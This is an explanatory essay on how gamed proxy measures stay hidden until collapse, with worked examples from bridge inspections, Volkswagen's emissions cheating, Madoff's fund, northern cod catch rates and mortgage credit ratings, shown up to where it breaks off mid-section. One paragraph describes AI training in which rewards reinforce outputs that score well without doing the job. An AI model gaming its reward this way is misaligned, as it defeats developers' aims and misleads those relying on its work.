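# When only collapse exposes a gamed measure: delay, losses and the difference AI could make

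## Proxies, gaming and the ways a gamed measure is found out

People often cannot observe the outcome they care about (the *underlying outcome*), or cannot observe it in time to act, so they rely on a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for it. An investor looks at a bond's credit rating because nobody yet knows whether the borrower will repay. A government looks at test scores because education itself is hard to measure. Anyone whose pay or reputation depends on a proxy has a reason to raise it, and sometimes the easiest way leaves the underlying outcome no better, or makes it worse. Auditors, employees and outside researchers catch much of this gaming, but the rest can continue for years, until borrowers default on highly rated loans or a dam with a valid stability certificate bursts.

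### A bridge and its score

For example, the owner of a suspension bridge wants it to carry traffic safely for decades, which is the underlying outcome. Nobody can measure that today, so an inspector gives the bridge a score out of 100 once a year. The score covers the road deck, the joints, the paint and the outside of the main cables, but not the steel wires inside the cables, because they lie under a wrapping that is expensive to open. The score stays at 92 while water gets in and corrodes the wires.

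Most proxies have this kind of gap. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces it to limits of time and money. Whoever designs a measure has to finish it before the long-term results are in, and can afford only so many test questions or reviewers. A journal editor wants to know whether other scientists can repeat a study's result, but has to accept or reject the paper before anyone finds out.

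*Gaming* means raising or holding up the proxy without a matching gain in the underlying outcome. In the crude version, an inspector copies last year's cable readings without climbing the tower. But gaming does not require deceit. An owner may sincerely believe in the score and move the maintenance budget to whatever the form covers. Or several honest inspection firms may differ a little in strictness, and the owner keeps hiring the ones that report good scores. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that selection alone can produce gaming, because rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy creates a pressure that pulls it away from the goal, whether or not anyone is aware of it. If the inspector honestly fills in a bad form and nobody's decisions favour higher scores, the measure is poor but not gamed.

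The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through a small example that carries over to the bridge. Let *x* be the condition of the parts on the form and *y* the condition of the hidden wires, and let the true value of the bridge be *x* + *y*. The budget allows any combination with 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, where neither can fall below zero, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The best plan sets both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An owner who maximises *x* alone pushes it to about 4.25 and lets *y* drop to zero. If the bridge started at 3 and 3, its score has risen from 3 to 4.25 while its true value has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it started at 2 and 2, the true value has gone up slightly, from 4 to 4.25. So chasing a proxy does not always do harm, and much depends on how far the unmeasured part can fall. (A simple sum is also too kind to a real bridge,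 since no amount of fresh paint makes up for a snapped cable.)

The general idea is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits the better-known version to Marilyn Strathern: a measure stops measuring well once people adopt it as their target. The social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have reached the idea before Goodhart, according to *Building less-flawed metrics*. John and colleagues illustrate it with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a cent for every rat's tail. Live rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, some residents began breeding rats, and when the payments stopped the breeders released them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the underlying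 statistical point, that a correlation between proxy and outcome in past data does not guarantee that the policy that maximises one will maximise the other. It adds that some proxies remain reliable under pressure.

### How gaming comes to light

A gamed measure, such as a faked bridge inspection, is found out in five main ways. An auditor checks the inspector's work and has the cable opened. An insider reports that nobody climbed the tower. An outsider measures the outcome independently, for instance with microphones that pick up snapping wires. A statistician notices that the cable readings have matched to the last decimal for six years. Finally, the bridge may fall and expose the faked inspection.

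Insiders play a large part in uncovering fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which covers 2,402 cases, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. External audit uncovered only a few per cent, although 83% of the victim organisations had their accounts audited externally. Frauds that surveillance or monitoring picked up had run for a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those that the organisation learned of from the police.

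These figures apply only loosely to gamed measures, because nine in ten of the cases involved plain theft or misuse of assets. Only 6% involved false financial statements, the category closest to gaming a proxy, though these had the highest median loss, at $1 million. The sample also includes only frauds that somebody found and investigated. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) reported a similar spread for large companies: employees revealed 19% of frauds, industry regulators 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the US securities regulator 6%. Before the American accounting reform of 2002, people whose job was to find fraud discovered only 35% of the cases.

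Every way of exposing a gamed measure except collapse therefore depends on someone with the access and skill to see the problem and the honesty to report it, and often that person turns up by luck. Collapse doesn't depend on such a person, because anyone can see that a bridge has fallen without knowing about steel, and falsified records can't prevent the fall. It is the last resort because it exposes the problem only after the harm has happened.

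### Exposure by collapse

*Exposure by collapse* requires three things:

- someone gamed the proxy;
- the underlying outcome visibly failed;
- the failure led people to discover the gaming, which no earlier check had revealed.

Volkswagen's diesel cheating was blatant, but it does not qualify as a case that only collapse exposed. American regulators tested new models on laboratory rollers, called a dynamometer, using a published driving cycle. The laboratory reading of nitrogen oxides was the proxy, and emissions on the road were the underlying outcome. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its supervisors had realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new American limit and attract enough buyers. Engineers instead wrote software that recognised the driving cycle and cut back the emission controls whenever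 the car was not being tested. Some of them objected that autumn, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000.

A road test by people who were not looking for fraud exposed the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in ordinary driving. It commissioned West Virginia University, whose emissions centre, CAFEE, tested three cars in the laboratory and on the road between March and May 2013, according to the centre's timeline (CAFEE, 2019). Two were Volkswagens. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard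 allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much.

The underlying outcome had been failing all along, on a very large scale, without anything that looked like a collapse. ICCT cites an estimate that suspiciously high diesel emissions, from all makers and not just Volkswagen, caused 124,000 premature deaths between 2009 and 2024. Such deaths are scattered over many years and have many possible causes, so no single death can be traced to a car.

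Bernard Madoff's investment fund is a less clear case. The proxy was the balance on clients' statements, and the underlying outcome was whether the money existed. According to the complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2008), Madoff told a senior employee in the first week of December 2008 that clients had asked to withdraw about $7 billion and that he was struggling to find the cash. Soon afterwards, according to the SEC's announcement of the case, he told two senior employees that he had "absolutely nothing" and had been running a giant Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with new investors' money.

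Madoff's fund counts as exposure by collapse, although he confessed and the fund had arguably failed long before. The sequence suggests that he confessed because he could no longer pay, and the shortfall became visible only when clients asked for their money. By then virtually all the fund's assets appeared to be missing, as Langton (2008), in *Wall Street hedge fund trader accused of massive fraud*, reported from the SEC's account. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* quotes the SEC's inspector general, who concluded that the agency could have uncovered the scheme at any time from June 1992. The date of the collapse is when people found out about the loss, much of which was older.

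A bridge can also fall when every inspector was honest. The inspection form may have left out the inside of the cables because nobody thought to include it, or a ship may have hit a pier. The morning after, such a collapse looks the same as one that followed gamed inspections.

### Knowing that something was wrong, and knowing what

*Attribution* means establishing what caused a failure. Anyone can infer from a collapsed bridge that it was too weak for its load. It takes much longer to work out whether the cause was the design, the weather, a useless form filled in honestly or a dishonest inspector, as it did after the Morandi bridge in Genoa fell in 2018 and the Brumadinho dam in Brazil burst in 2019. Investigators have to compare what remains of the structure with its paperwork, which the people who gamed the score usually hold.

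A mechanical failure nearly exposed Volkswagen's cheating. In 2012 hardware began to fail in some of its American diesels. Its engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could take for long. They explained this to two supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then refined the software so that cars started in road mode and the program also checked for movement of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the change in cars already on the road during maintenance and told customers that it was an improvement. The cheating had probably caused the failures that owners saw, but a broken exhaust part gave them no reason to suspect the emissions test.

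Even good measurements did not establish the cause. The road tests ended in May 2013, and Volkswagen admitted to the software on September 3, 2015. For much of that time, California's air regulator asked increasingly specific questions, and Volkswagen answered with proposed fixes and false explanations such as driving patterns. The deadlock ended because regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models and because, on August 19, 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told them that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had assured California in March 2015 that the larger 3.0-litre engines did not have the problem. It received approval to sell the new models the next day, and conceded only in November that these engines also had a defeat device.

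The *delay* is the time from the start of the gaming to its exposure, when people discover it. It therefore includes any time when people are still arguing about the cause of an anomaly or a collapse. For Volkswagen's smaller engines, the delay was at least six years from the first sales, and more than two of those years came after the road tests.

When no check catches gaming, the practical questions are how long it goes undiscovered, how much people lose in the meantime, what they can still save once they know, and whether AI changes any of the answers. AI systems come to optimise proxies through their training. Developers score a model's outputs with a measurable reward, such as a prediction of human ratings, another model's judgement or an automatic test, and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the reward captures only part of what the developers want, these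 adjustments can also reinforce outputs that score well without doing the job. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to Goodhart's law.

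## Why a gamed measure can look sound for years

A suspension bridge may stand for another twenty years after its inspector starts copying the previous year's cable readings instead of taking new ones. In the meantime, either the harm has not happened yet, or it has happened and nobody can see it. An investment fund may not have had a bad year yet, or a fraudster may have enough new deposits to pay everyone who asks. Steel may be stronger than its load requires. Fishing crews may be so good at finding fish that their catches hold up while the fish disappear.

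### Losses that come rarely

Investors judge a fund manager largely by past returns, which are a proxy for the ability to pick investments that beat the market. Foster and Young showed in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010) that managers without this ability can collect a sizable part of the fees intended for managers who have it.

Fund managers can report good returns for years by selling bets that seldom lose. For example, a manager puts the clients' money into safe government bills and uses it to back a kind of insurance. The fund collects a premium and pays out if the stock market falls by more than a third within the year. In most years the market doesn't fall that far, and the manager reports the premium as profit.

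Suppose the bet has a 10% chance each year of losing everything, and that it breaks even on average. If *r* is the return in a good year, then 0.9 × (1 + *r*) = 1, so *r* is about 11.1%. The fund has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of surviving five years and a 35% chance (0.9^10) of surviving ten. A client who put in $100 has $169 after five good years and $287 after ten. Averaged over all the funds that sell this bet, including the ones that went to zero, a $100 investment is still worth $100 before the manager's fees.

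Until the loss arrives, a manager who sells the bet has the same record as a skilled manager who really does earn 11.1% a year, so no statistical test can tell them apart. An investor can only reason from the length of the record. Suppose that 10 managers in every 100 are skilled and the other 90 sell the bet. After five years, all 10 skilled managers and about 53 of the others have perfect records, so a manager with a perfect record has a 16% chance of being skilled. After ten years, about 31 of the others are left, and the chance has risen to only 24%, from 10% at the start.

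Rarer losses make a lack of skill even harder to detect. If the bet fails in only 2% of years, about 74 of the 90 unskilled managers still have perfect records after ten years, and a manager with such a record has a 12% chance of being skilled. The manager earns less from this bet, about two percentage points a year on top of the interest on the bills, but can expect to go much longer before it fails. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* likewise singles out bets with very rare and large losses as a good way to pass off luck as skill.

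Changing how managers are paid helps less than one might expect. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008), an earlier version of the argument, examines contracts with no penalty for poor results. Under these, an unskilled manager can earn fees at least as high, per dollar of expected return, as the most skilled managers. Bonuses can be postponed or clawed back after a loss, but with the 10% bet, a manager whose first bonus is held back for five years still receives it 59% of the time. A heavy fine for losses would deter some of the unskilled, but it would also put off skilled managers, who have bad years too.

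*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones on their returns alone, and that reforms need to come with transparency about what managers hold and how they trade. With that transparency, anyone who could read the fund's contracts would spot the insurance immediately. For an investor who sees only the returns, the timing of exposure depends on luck, and the wait for the 10% bet averages ten years. Even the loss may not show whether the manager was skilled, because the manager can blame it on a once-in-a-century crash.

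### New money covering old gaps

Bernard Madoff could report steady gains without finding a bet that seldom lost, because he was not investing his clients' money. When he pleaded guilty in March 2009, he told the court that he had deposited their money in an account at Chase Manhattan Bank and paid withdrawals from the same account. He had told clients that he was buying shares in large American companies and using options to limit the risk. His staff printed statements and confirmations for trades that never took place, and the statements showed gains in good markets and bad.

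A scheme like this can last a long time because most clients leave most of their money in it. Suppose a fund collects $100 million, invests none of it and reports gains of 10% a year, and its clients withdraw 5% of their stated balances at the end of each year. In the first year they take out $5.5 million, which leaves $94.5 million in the bank against $104.5 million on the statements. The gap widens every year, but the fund can meet every withdrawal for thirteen years without new clients. By then the statements total $177 million and the bank account holds less than $6 million.

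New deposits prolong this further. They also make the eventual shortfall larger, because each dollar deposited adds a dollar to what the fund owes, and that debt then grows by 10% a year on paper.

The fund in the example is vulnerable to many clients withdrawing their money at the same time. After eight years it has about $48 million in the bank and owes $142 million. If clients ask for a third of their balances, or $52 million, at the end of the ninth year, the fund collapses five years earlier than it otherwise would.

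Something like this happened to Madoff in 2008. The financial crisis left many investors short of cash and made new deposits hard to find, and his clients asked for more than he could pay. His statements had not become any less convincing. Clients probably wanted the money mainly because they had lost so much elsewhere. A suspicious client who had tested him a few years earlier by taking some money out would have received it, and would have come away reassured. (Rising house prices covered up weak mortgages in a similar way before 2007, since a borrower who fell behind could sell or refinance.)

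### Spare strength

Engineers build structures to carry far more than their normal load, and this reserve can wear away for years before anything visible happens. Suppose the bridge's main cables can at first carry 2.5 times their load, and corrosion destroys 3% of the original wires each year. The cables fail after twenty years, when 60% of the wires are gone.

At the start, each wire carries 40% of what it could bear. As wires break, the others take on their load, and the figure rises to 57% after ten years, 73% after fifteen, 87% after eighteen and 100% after twenty. Cars cross the bridge every day of those twenty years, and the inspector's score of 92 seems to fit what everyone can see. The damaged stretch of cable lengthens slightly under the extra stress, but nobody on the road will notice if the corrosion affects only a few metres.

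The calculation assumes a constant load, but real loads vary. In the seventeenth year the remaining wires carry about 82% of what they can bear on a normal day, so a day with a load 25% heavier than usual would bring the bridge down three years early. Corrosion would still be the underlying cause, but the timing may depend on traffic or weather. As with Madoff's clients, the shock that ends the delay can be unrelated to the gaming.

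Some structures give more warning than others before they fail. A steel beam may bend before it breaks, but the Brumadinho dam failed through static liquefaction, in which waterlogged material that has behaved like a solid suddenly loses its strength and flows. A larger safety margin protects the public from honest mistakes, but it also means that a falsified score goes uncontradicted for more years.

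### Catch rates and the northern cod

Fishery managers can't count the fish in the sea, so they often use the catch rate, such as the tonnes of cod a boat lands per hour of trawling, as a proxy for how many fish there are. If fish were evenly scattered and boats trawled at random, half as many fish would mean half the catch rate. But crews look for fish, and many species gather in dense groups, so crews can still find the remaining groups when the total shrinks.

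Fisheries scientists describe this with a power curve:

catch rate = *q* × *N*^*b*

Here *N* is the number of fish and *q* depends on the boats and their gear. If *b* is 1, the catch rate is proportional to the number of fish. If *b* is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the number of fish, which scientists call *hyperstability*. With *b* at 0.5, a 90% fall in the number of fish lowers the catch rate by only about 68%, because the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32.

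| Value of *b* | Fall in catch rate when half the fish are gone | Fall in catch rate when 90% are gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 41% | 82% |
| 0.64 | 36% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |

The two middle rows come from data. Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001), in *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, compared 297 series of catch rates with the results of research trawl surveys. The average *b* was between 0.64 and 0.75 for cod, flatfish and the wider order that includes cod. Cod were the least hyperstable, though about three quarters of the estimated distribution of *b* for cod was still below 1. Simulations suggested all these estimates were about 10% too high, so the real effect is probably somewhat stronger.

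A fall of 68% or 77% is probably hard to miss, but the smaller falls that come earlier are easier to mistake for noise. Harley and colleagues also found that catch rates have a typical error of around 42% even for flatfish, the most precise group. A manager who sees catch rates drop by a third could easily blame a poor season, even though half the fish have already gone.

*The illusion of plenty* documents the effect in two recreational fisheries where anglers target fish that gather to spawn. It recommends giving catch rates less weight wherever independent data exist.

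The best-known case is the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. It was once one of the largest fisheries in the world, with catches peaking at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The stock declined through the 1970s, recovered in the 1980s and then collapsed. Canada imposed a fishing moratorium in 1992, and the total weight of mature fish reached its lowest point in 1995.

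*Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* sorted research survey trawls by how much cod they caught. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of nearly empty trawls, with less than 100 kg, rose from 76% to 97%, while the share with 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. But the share with more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, when it dropped to zero. The stock was thinning out nearly everywhere except in the dense patches, where crews want to fish.

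The catch rate could stay high without anyone lying, because skippers searched for fish to make a living and succeeded in finding them. This still counts as gaming in the broad sense, since their decisions favoured a high catch rate whether or not there were more fish.

Some people did hide things, though. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics* estimates that unreported catches in the inshore fishery may have tripled between the early 1980s and around 1990. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* documents non-scientific influence on what the fisheries department told the public about the cod.

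The inshore fishery also provided a warning. Over the 12 years up to the year before the moratorium, its fishermen reported that catch rates had fallen by 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets, even though they were using larger traps and finer mesh and leaving their nets out longer. Traps and gillnets stay in one place, so they can't follow the fish as a trawler can.

Researchers disagree about how the remaining cod came to be so concentrated. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* argues that northern fish moved south. It cites cod caught in the south in the early 1990s that had the antifreeze production, vertebral counts and slow growth typical of northern fish. Even the acoustic and trawl surveys rose in the south while the whole stock declined, so an independent measurement taken there would also have misled people. *Spatial and temporal variation*, by contrast,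 finds no shift in distribution.

It is also uncertain how long the decline stayed hidden. The survey trawls suggest a gradual thinning from 1981. The department's current model has the stock recovering through the 1980s and then crashing within a few years, amid extreme cold, overfishing and the collapse of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. It estimates that around 1992 to 1994, natural mortality alone was high enough to kill about 92% of cod aged five and over in a year. If the model is right, part of the collapse happened quickly. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* also cautions that not all the supposed lessons of the northern cod have been checked against the data. The case is therefore good evidence that dense patches can survive while a stock collapses, but weaker evidence that catch rates misled the government.

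Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, after 32 years of allowing only limited inshore fishing. SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* gives the quotas as 18,000 tonnes in 2024, 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. The latest assessment, from July 2026, estimates the weight of mature fish at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% interval of 423,000 to 696,000, and gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the "Healthy Zone". The assessment model uses research surveys, tagging, landings and measurements of capelin, but not commercial catch rates.

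But the zones are also a proxy, and their boundaries have moved. Fisheries and Oceans Canada defines the Healthy Zone as more than 80% of the stock size that would support the largest sustainable catch, and the Critical Zone as less than 40% of it. It has repeatedly lowered its estimate of that stock size, partly because of changes in the biology of the fish. The department warns that the cod's status has therefore tended to improve more with each assessment than the amount of fish justifies.

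Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) goes further and argues that the new label does not reflect a meaningful increase in cod. That seems too strong, since the department's current model puts the weight of mature fish at 284,000 tonnes in 2022 and 542,000 in 2026. Oceana Canada's stronger point is that the department recently classed the same amount of fish as critically depleted. On the new scale, the 2022 stock was already 1.2 times the critical limit.

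Tag returns have also not risen with catches. The department does not yet understand why, and it has left the tagging data since 2020 out of the model. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, recommended holding total catches at the 2025 level of 42,867 tonnes until the growth had lasted longer. The department projects a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if catches are one and a half times that level, which is close to what Canada has now allowed.

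### How long frauds last

Nobody keeps statistics on gamed measures, but there are figures for fraud. In the ACFE's 2026 survey, the median fraud lasted 12 months before discovery. The figure was 18 months in the 2016 edition, fell to 12 by 2022 and has stayed there. Financial statement frauds, which most resemble a gamed measure, lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted 8 months, and those by owners and executives lasted 23.

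| Time before discovery | Share of cases | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 5 years | 5% | $1,115,000 |

The longer frauds cost much more, but probably not only because they lasted longer. Executives can steal larger sums and are better placed to hide the theft, so some frauds would have been both long and expensive even if losses did not grow with time.

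These figures leave out every fraud that nobody found. The survey accepted only cases with a completed investigation and a reasonably certain culprit. To see how much this matters, imagine three frauds that start on the same day. An auditor finds one after a year, and the other two are still running ten years later. A survey of detected frauds would report a typical delay of one year, when the true median is more than ten. (The survey also has a bias in the other direction, because it asked each investigator for the largest recent case, and large frauds tend to be long ones.)

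The proportions in this example are plausible. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the fall of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many corporate frauds go undetected. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, and after Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely, and journalists and investors were scrutinizing the companies too.

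The authors counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large American companies. Suppose that fraud was equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. Then the normal detection rate is the share of other companies where fraud came to light, divided by the share of former Andersen clients where it did. If those shares were 2% and 6%, one in three fraudulent companies would be caught in normal times.

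One third is the paper's best estimate, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate varies with the type of misconduct, from 29% for frauds that auditors exposed to 52% for cases that the US securities regulator pursued. Some of the counts are small, and the auditors' category has only 21 frauds. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because companies nearly always settle such cases before a verdict.

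The assumption that the two groups were equally fraudulent holds up fairly well, since Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of misconduct from 1998 to 2000. The assumption that the scrutiny found everything is surely too generous, so the true detection rate is probably below one third.

Dyck and colleagues conclude that the scrutiny increased the number of frauds discovered. If it had only sped up discovery, former Andersen clients should have had fewer frauds left to find afterwards, but they found no significant difference between these clients and other companies from 2004 to 2006.

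The median of 12 months is therefore best read as the typical delay for frauds that someone caught. Madoff's fraud ran for at least sixteen years, although the SEC's inspector general thought the agency could have uncovered it as early as 1992. It would fall in the table's last row, with the 5% of cases that lasted more than five years, and it entered the statistics only because his clients wanted their money back.

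## Mortgage ratings and the defaults of 2007

Madoff's clients relied on figures that his staff had made up, whereas the credit ratings on American mortgage securities came from large, established firms that used statistical models and real loan data. Professional investors worldwide trusted these ratings. The rating was the proxy, and the underlying outcome was whether homeowners would repay enough for the securities' buyers to get their money back.

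### From home loans to triple-A securities

In the years before 2007, American lenders sold many of their home loans to investment banks. A bank put a few thousand loans into a trust, and the trust sold bonds, called mortgage-backed securities, that passed on the homeowners' payments.

The trust divided its bonds into layers, or *tranches*. If homeowners stop paying, the bottom tranche absorbs the losses until nothing is left of it, and then the next one up starts to lose money. For example, a pool of $100 million might have these tranches:

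- $80 million rated triple-A, the highest grade;
- $12 million rated double-A or single-A;
- $3 million rated triple-B, the lowest grade that still counts as "investment grade";
- $5 million with a lower rating or none.

If one borrower in five defaults and each default costs 40% of the loan, the pool loses $8 million. That wipes out the bottom two tranches, and investors in the other tranches are repaid in full.

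The rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, had to judge how thick the layers below the triple-A tranche needed to be. Analysts call this cushion *subordination*. It is 20% in the example, and riskier loans need more. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) reports that 80 to 95% of a typical deal was rated triple-A, even though the loans were subprime or Alt-A. Subprime loans went to borrowers with poor credit. Alt-A loans were a grade better but often lacked documents such as proof of income.

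Banks then bought the lower tranches of many different pools, combined them into a new pool and divided that into tranches too. The result was a *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO, and most of it again received a triple-A rating. That rating made sense only if the lower tranches of different pools were unlikely to fail together.

Suppose a CDO buys the $3 million triple-B tranche from each of 100 pools like the one above, and $225 million of its $300 million is rated triple-A. If all 100 pools suffer the same percentage loss, investors lose the following:

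| Loss in every mortgage pool | Mortgage triple-A | Mortgage triple-B | CDO triple-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6% | 0% | 33% | 11% |
| 7% | 0% | 67% | 56% |
| 8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 23% | 4% | 100% | 100% |

When losses in the mortgage pools rise from 5% to 8%, the CDO's triple-A tranche goes from sound to worthless, while the pools' own triple-A tranches lose nothing. Two securities with the same rating could therefore behave very differently in a housing crash.

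### Where the gaming came in

The bank that issued a security also paid for its rating, and it could choose which agency to hire. An agency that insisted on a larger cushion against losses risked losing the fee to a competitor. Ashcraft and colleagues quote Jerry Fons, a former Moody's executive, who told Congress that the major banks found it relatively easy to play the agencies off against each other. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which examined the agencies after the crisis, reported that the top three increased their combined annual revenue from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex securities.

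In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) describe a possible case of this *rating shopping*. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that companies in different industries default independently, which made it easier to get a high rating. In December 2005 S&P updated its criteria and put 35 tranches from 18 deals on a watch list. S&P alone had rated 14 of the 18 deals. An analyst at Nomura Securities thought the issuers had probably shopped for the most lenient agency.

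Gaming also happened before the loans reached a rating agency. For "low-doc" loans, borrowers stated their income without having to prove it, and a lender that planned to sell the loan had less reason to check. Ashcraft and colleagues note that in 2010 New York's attorney general was reportedly investigating eight large issuers over allegations that they had misreported information about the loans and reverse-engineered the agencies' models, sometimes with help from former agency employees. An agency that received false loan data could produce a bad rating even with a sound model.

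### Rising house prices hid weak loans

A homeowner who can't make the payments doesn't have to default if the house has gained value. Suppose a family borrows $190,000 to buy a $200,000 house and loses its income two years later. If the house is now worth $220,000, the family can sell it, pay $13,200 in selling costs, repay the loan and keep $16,800. If the house is worth $180,000, a sale leaves them almost $21,000 short, so the family will probably default.

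Refinancing worked similarly. A new lender offered a larger loan against the higher value of the house, and the family could use the extra cash to keep up its payments for another year or two. The old loan went into the statistics as repaid in full. The family now owed more, so it depended even more on house prices continuing to rise.

Lending standards could therefore fall a long way without much effect on defaults. Suppose 5 of every 100 borrowers ran into trouble under careful lending, and 20 of every 100 under careless lending. As long as nearly all the borrowers in trouble could sell their homes or refinance, the default rate would be close to zero in both cases.

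In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011) tried to separate loan quality from the effect of house prices. They used data on individual subprime loans and adjusted each year's loan performance for differences in the borrowers, the loan terms and the state of the economy. This matters because rising house prices can hide worse lending. Suppose 10% of one year's loans fall behind, and 8% of the next year's. If much faster growth in house prices should alone have cut the rate to 6%, the second year's loans were worse despite the lower rate.

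After these adjustments, loan quality fell for six consecutive years before the crisis. Demyanyk and Van Hemert conclude that the problems could have been detected long before, but that rapid house price growth between 2003 and 2005 masked them. They also find that the firms that packaged the loans were somewhat aware of the decline. The individual loan records already existed in 2005, but an analyst then would have found it harder to measure the effect of house prices because they had not yet fallen.

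The triple-A securities' record looked even better than the loans', because they lost nothing until a pool's whole cushion was gone. By S&P's count, only 0.04% of the mortgage securities it had initially rated triple-A had defaulted by September 15, 2007, two months after the agencies' first mass downgrades.

### From the first warnings to the downgrades

Moody's and S&P warned the public about problems in the mortgage market as early as 2003, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate subcommittee's report. Their analysts knew about lax lending, unsustainable house prices and growing fraud. Yet the agencies kept issuing inflated ratings until July 2007.

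House prices stopped rising in 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which investigated the causes of the crisis for the US government, describes an early sign of trouble that November. The rating agencies put some tranches of one deal, backed by loans from the lender Fremont Investment & Loan, on watch for a possible downgrade. An index that tracked the cost of insuring low-rated mortgage securities against default then dropped. It fell again in December, after two mortgage companies, Ownit and Sebring, shut down.

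The agencies waited another seven months. On July 10, 2007, S&P announced that it might downgrade 612 subprime securities with an original value of $7.35 billion, and Moody's downgraded 399, worth $5.2 billion. Two days later, S&P downgraded 498 of the 612. By the end of the month it had downgraded more than 1,000 mortgage securities and almost 100 CDO securities. The Senate report also found that Moody's issued about 675 new ratings on mortgage securities between July 5 and July 11, nearly double its weekly average in the month before. The report raises the question of whether the agencies rushed these ratings to collect the fees while they still could.

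The next day, The Washington Times (2007) reported that stocks, bonds and the dollar had fallen on the news. It put the affected bonds at more than $17 billion, somewhat above the later Senate figures, but either sum is tiny in a market of trillions. Investors presumably reacted so strongly because the agencies had also said they would change how they graded such loans, so any other mortgage rating might be cut next.

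Most triple-A ratings survived 2007. When Moody's downgraded another $33.4 billion of subprime securities that October, it affirmed the top rating on $258.6 billion, according to National Mortgage News. The big wave of downgrades came in 2008. Benmelech and Dlugosz count 36,880 downgrades by Moody's of mortgage securities, CDOs and similar products in the first nine months of that year, compared with 986 in all of 2006. Almost a third of the 2008 downgrades were of tranches rated triple-A. The average downgrade was 5.6 notches on a scale of about 21, compared with 2.2 for corporate bonds downgraded in the same months.

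In 2006 Moody's gave triple-A ratings to $869 billion worth of mortgage securities, more than 30 securities every working day, and 83% of them later lost that rating, according to an FCIC hearing statement quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. The Senate report adds that the agencies eventually cut the vast majority of triple-A ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to "junk" (below investment grade).

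This is a less clear case of exposure by collapse than a bridge that falls without warning, because the agencies' own analysts had seen the danger and traders had begun to react in late 2006. But the agencies did not correct the ratings until homeowners defaulted in large numbers. The correction itself then did damage. The Senate report concludes that the mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, triggered the financial crisis. One reason is that many regulations relied on ratings. A bank or insurer often had to hold more capital against a lower-rated security, and some pension funds could not buy such a security at all.

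### How far the ratings had slipped

Ashcraft and colleagues studied 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90% of the subprime and Alt-A deals of those years, with data on 12.1 million loans. They estimated each pool's risk from information available at the time, then checked whether riskier pools had thicker cushions against losses.

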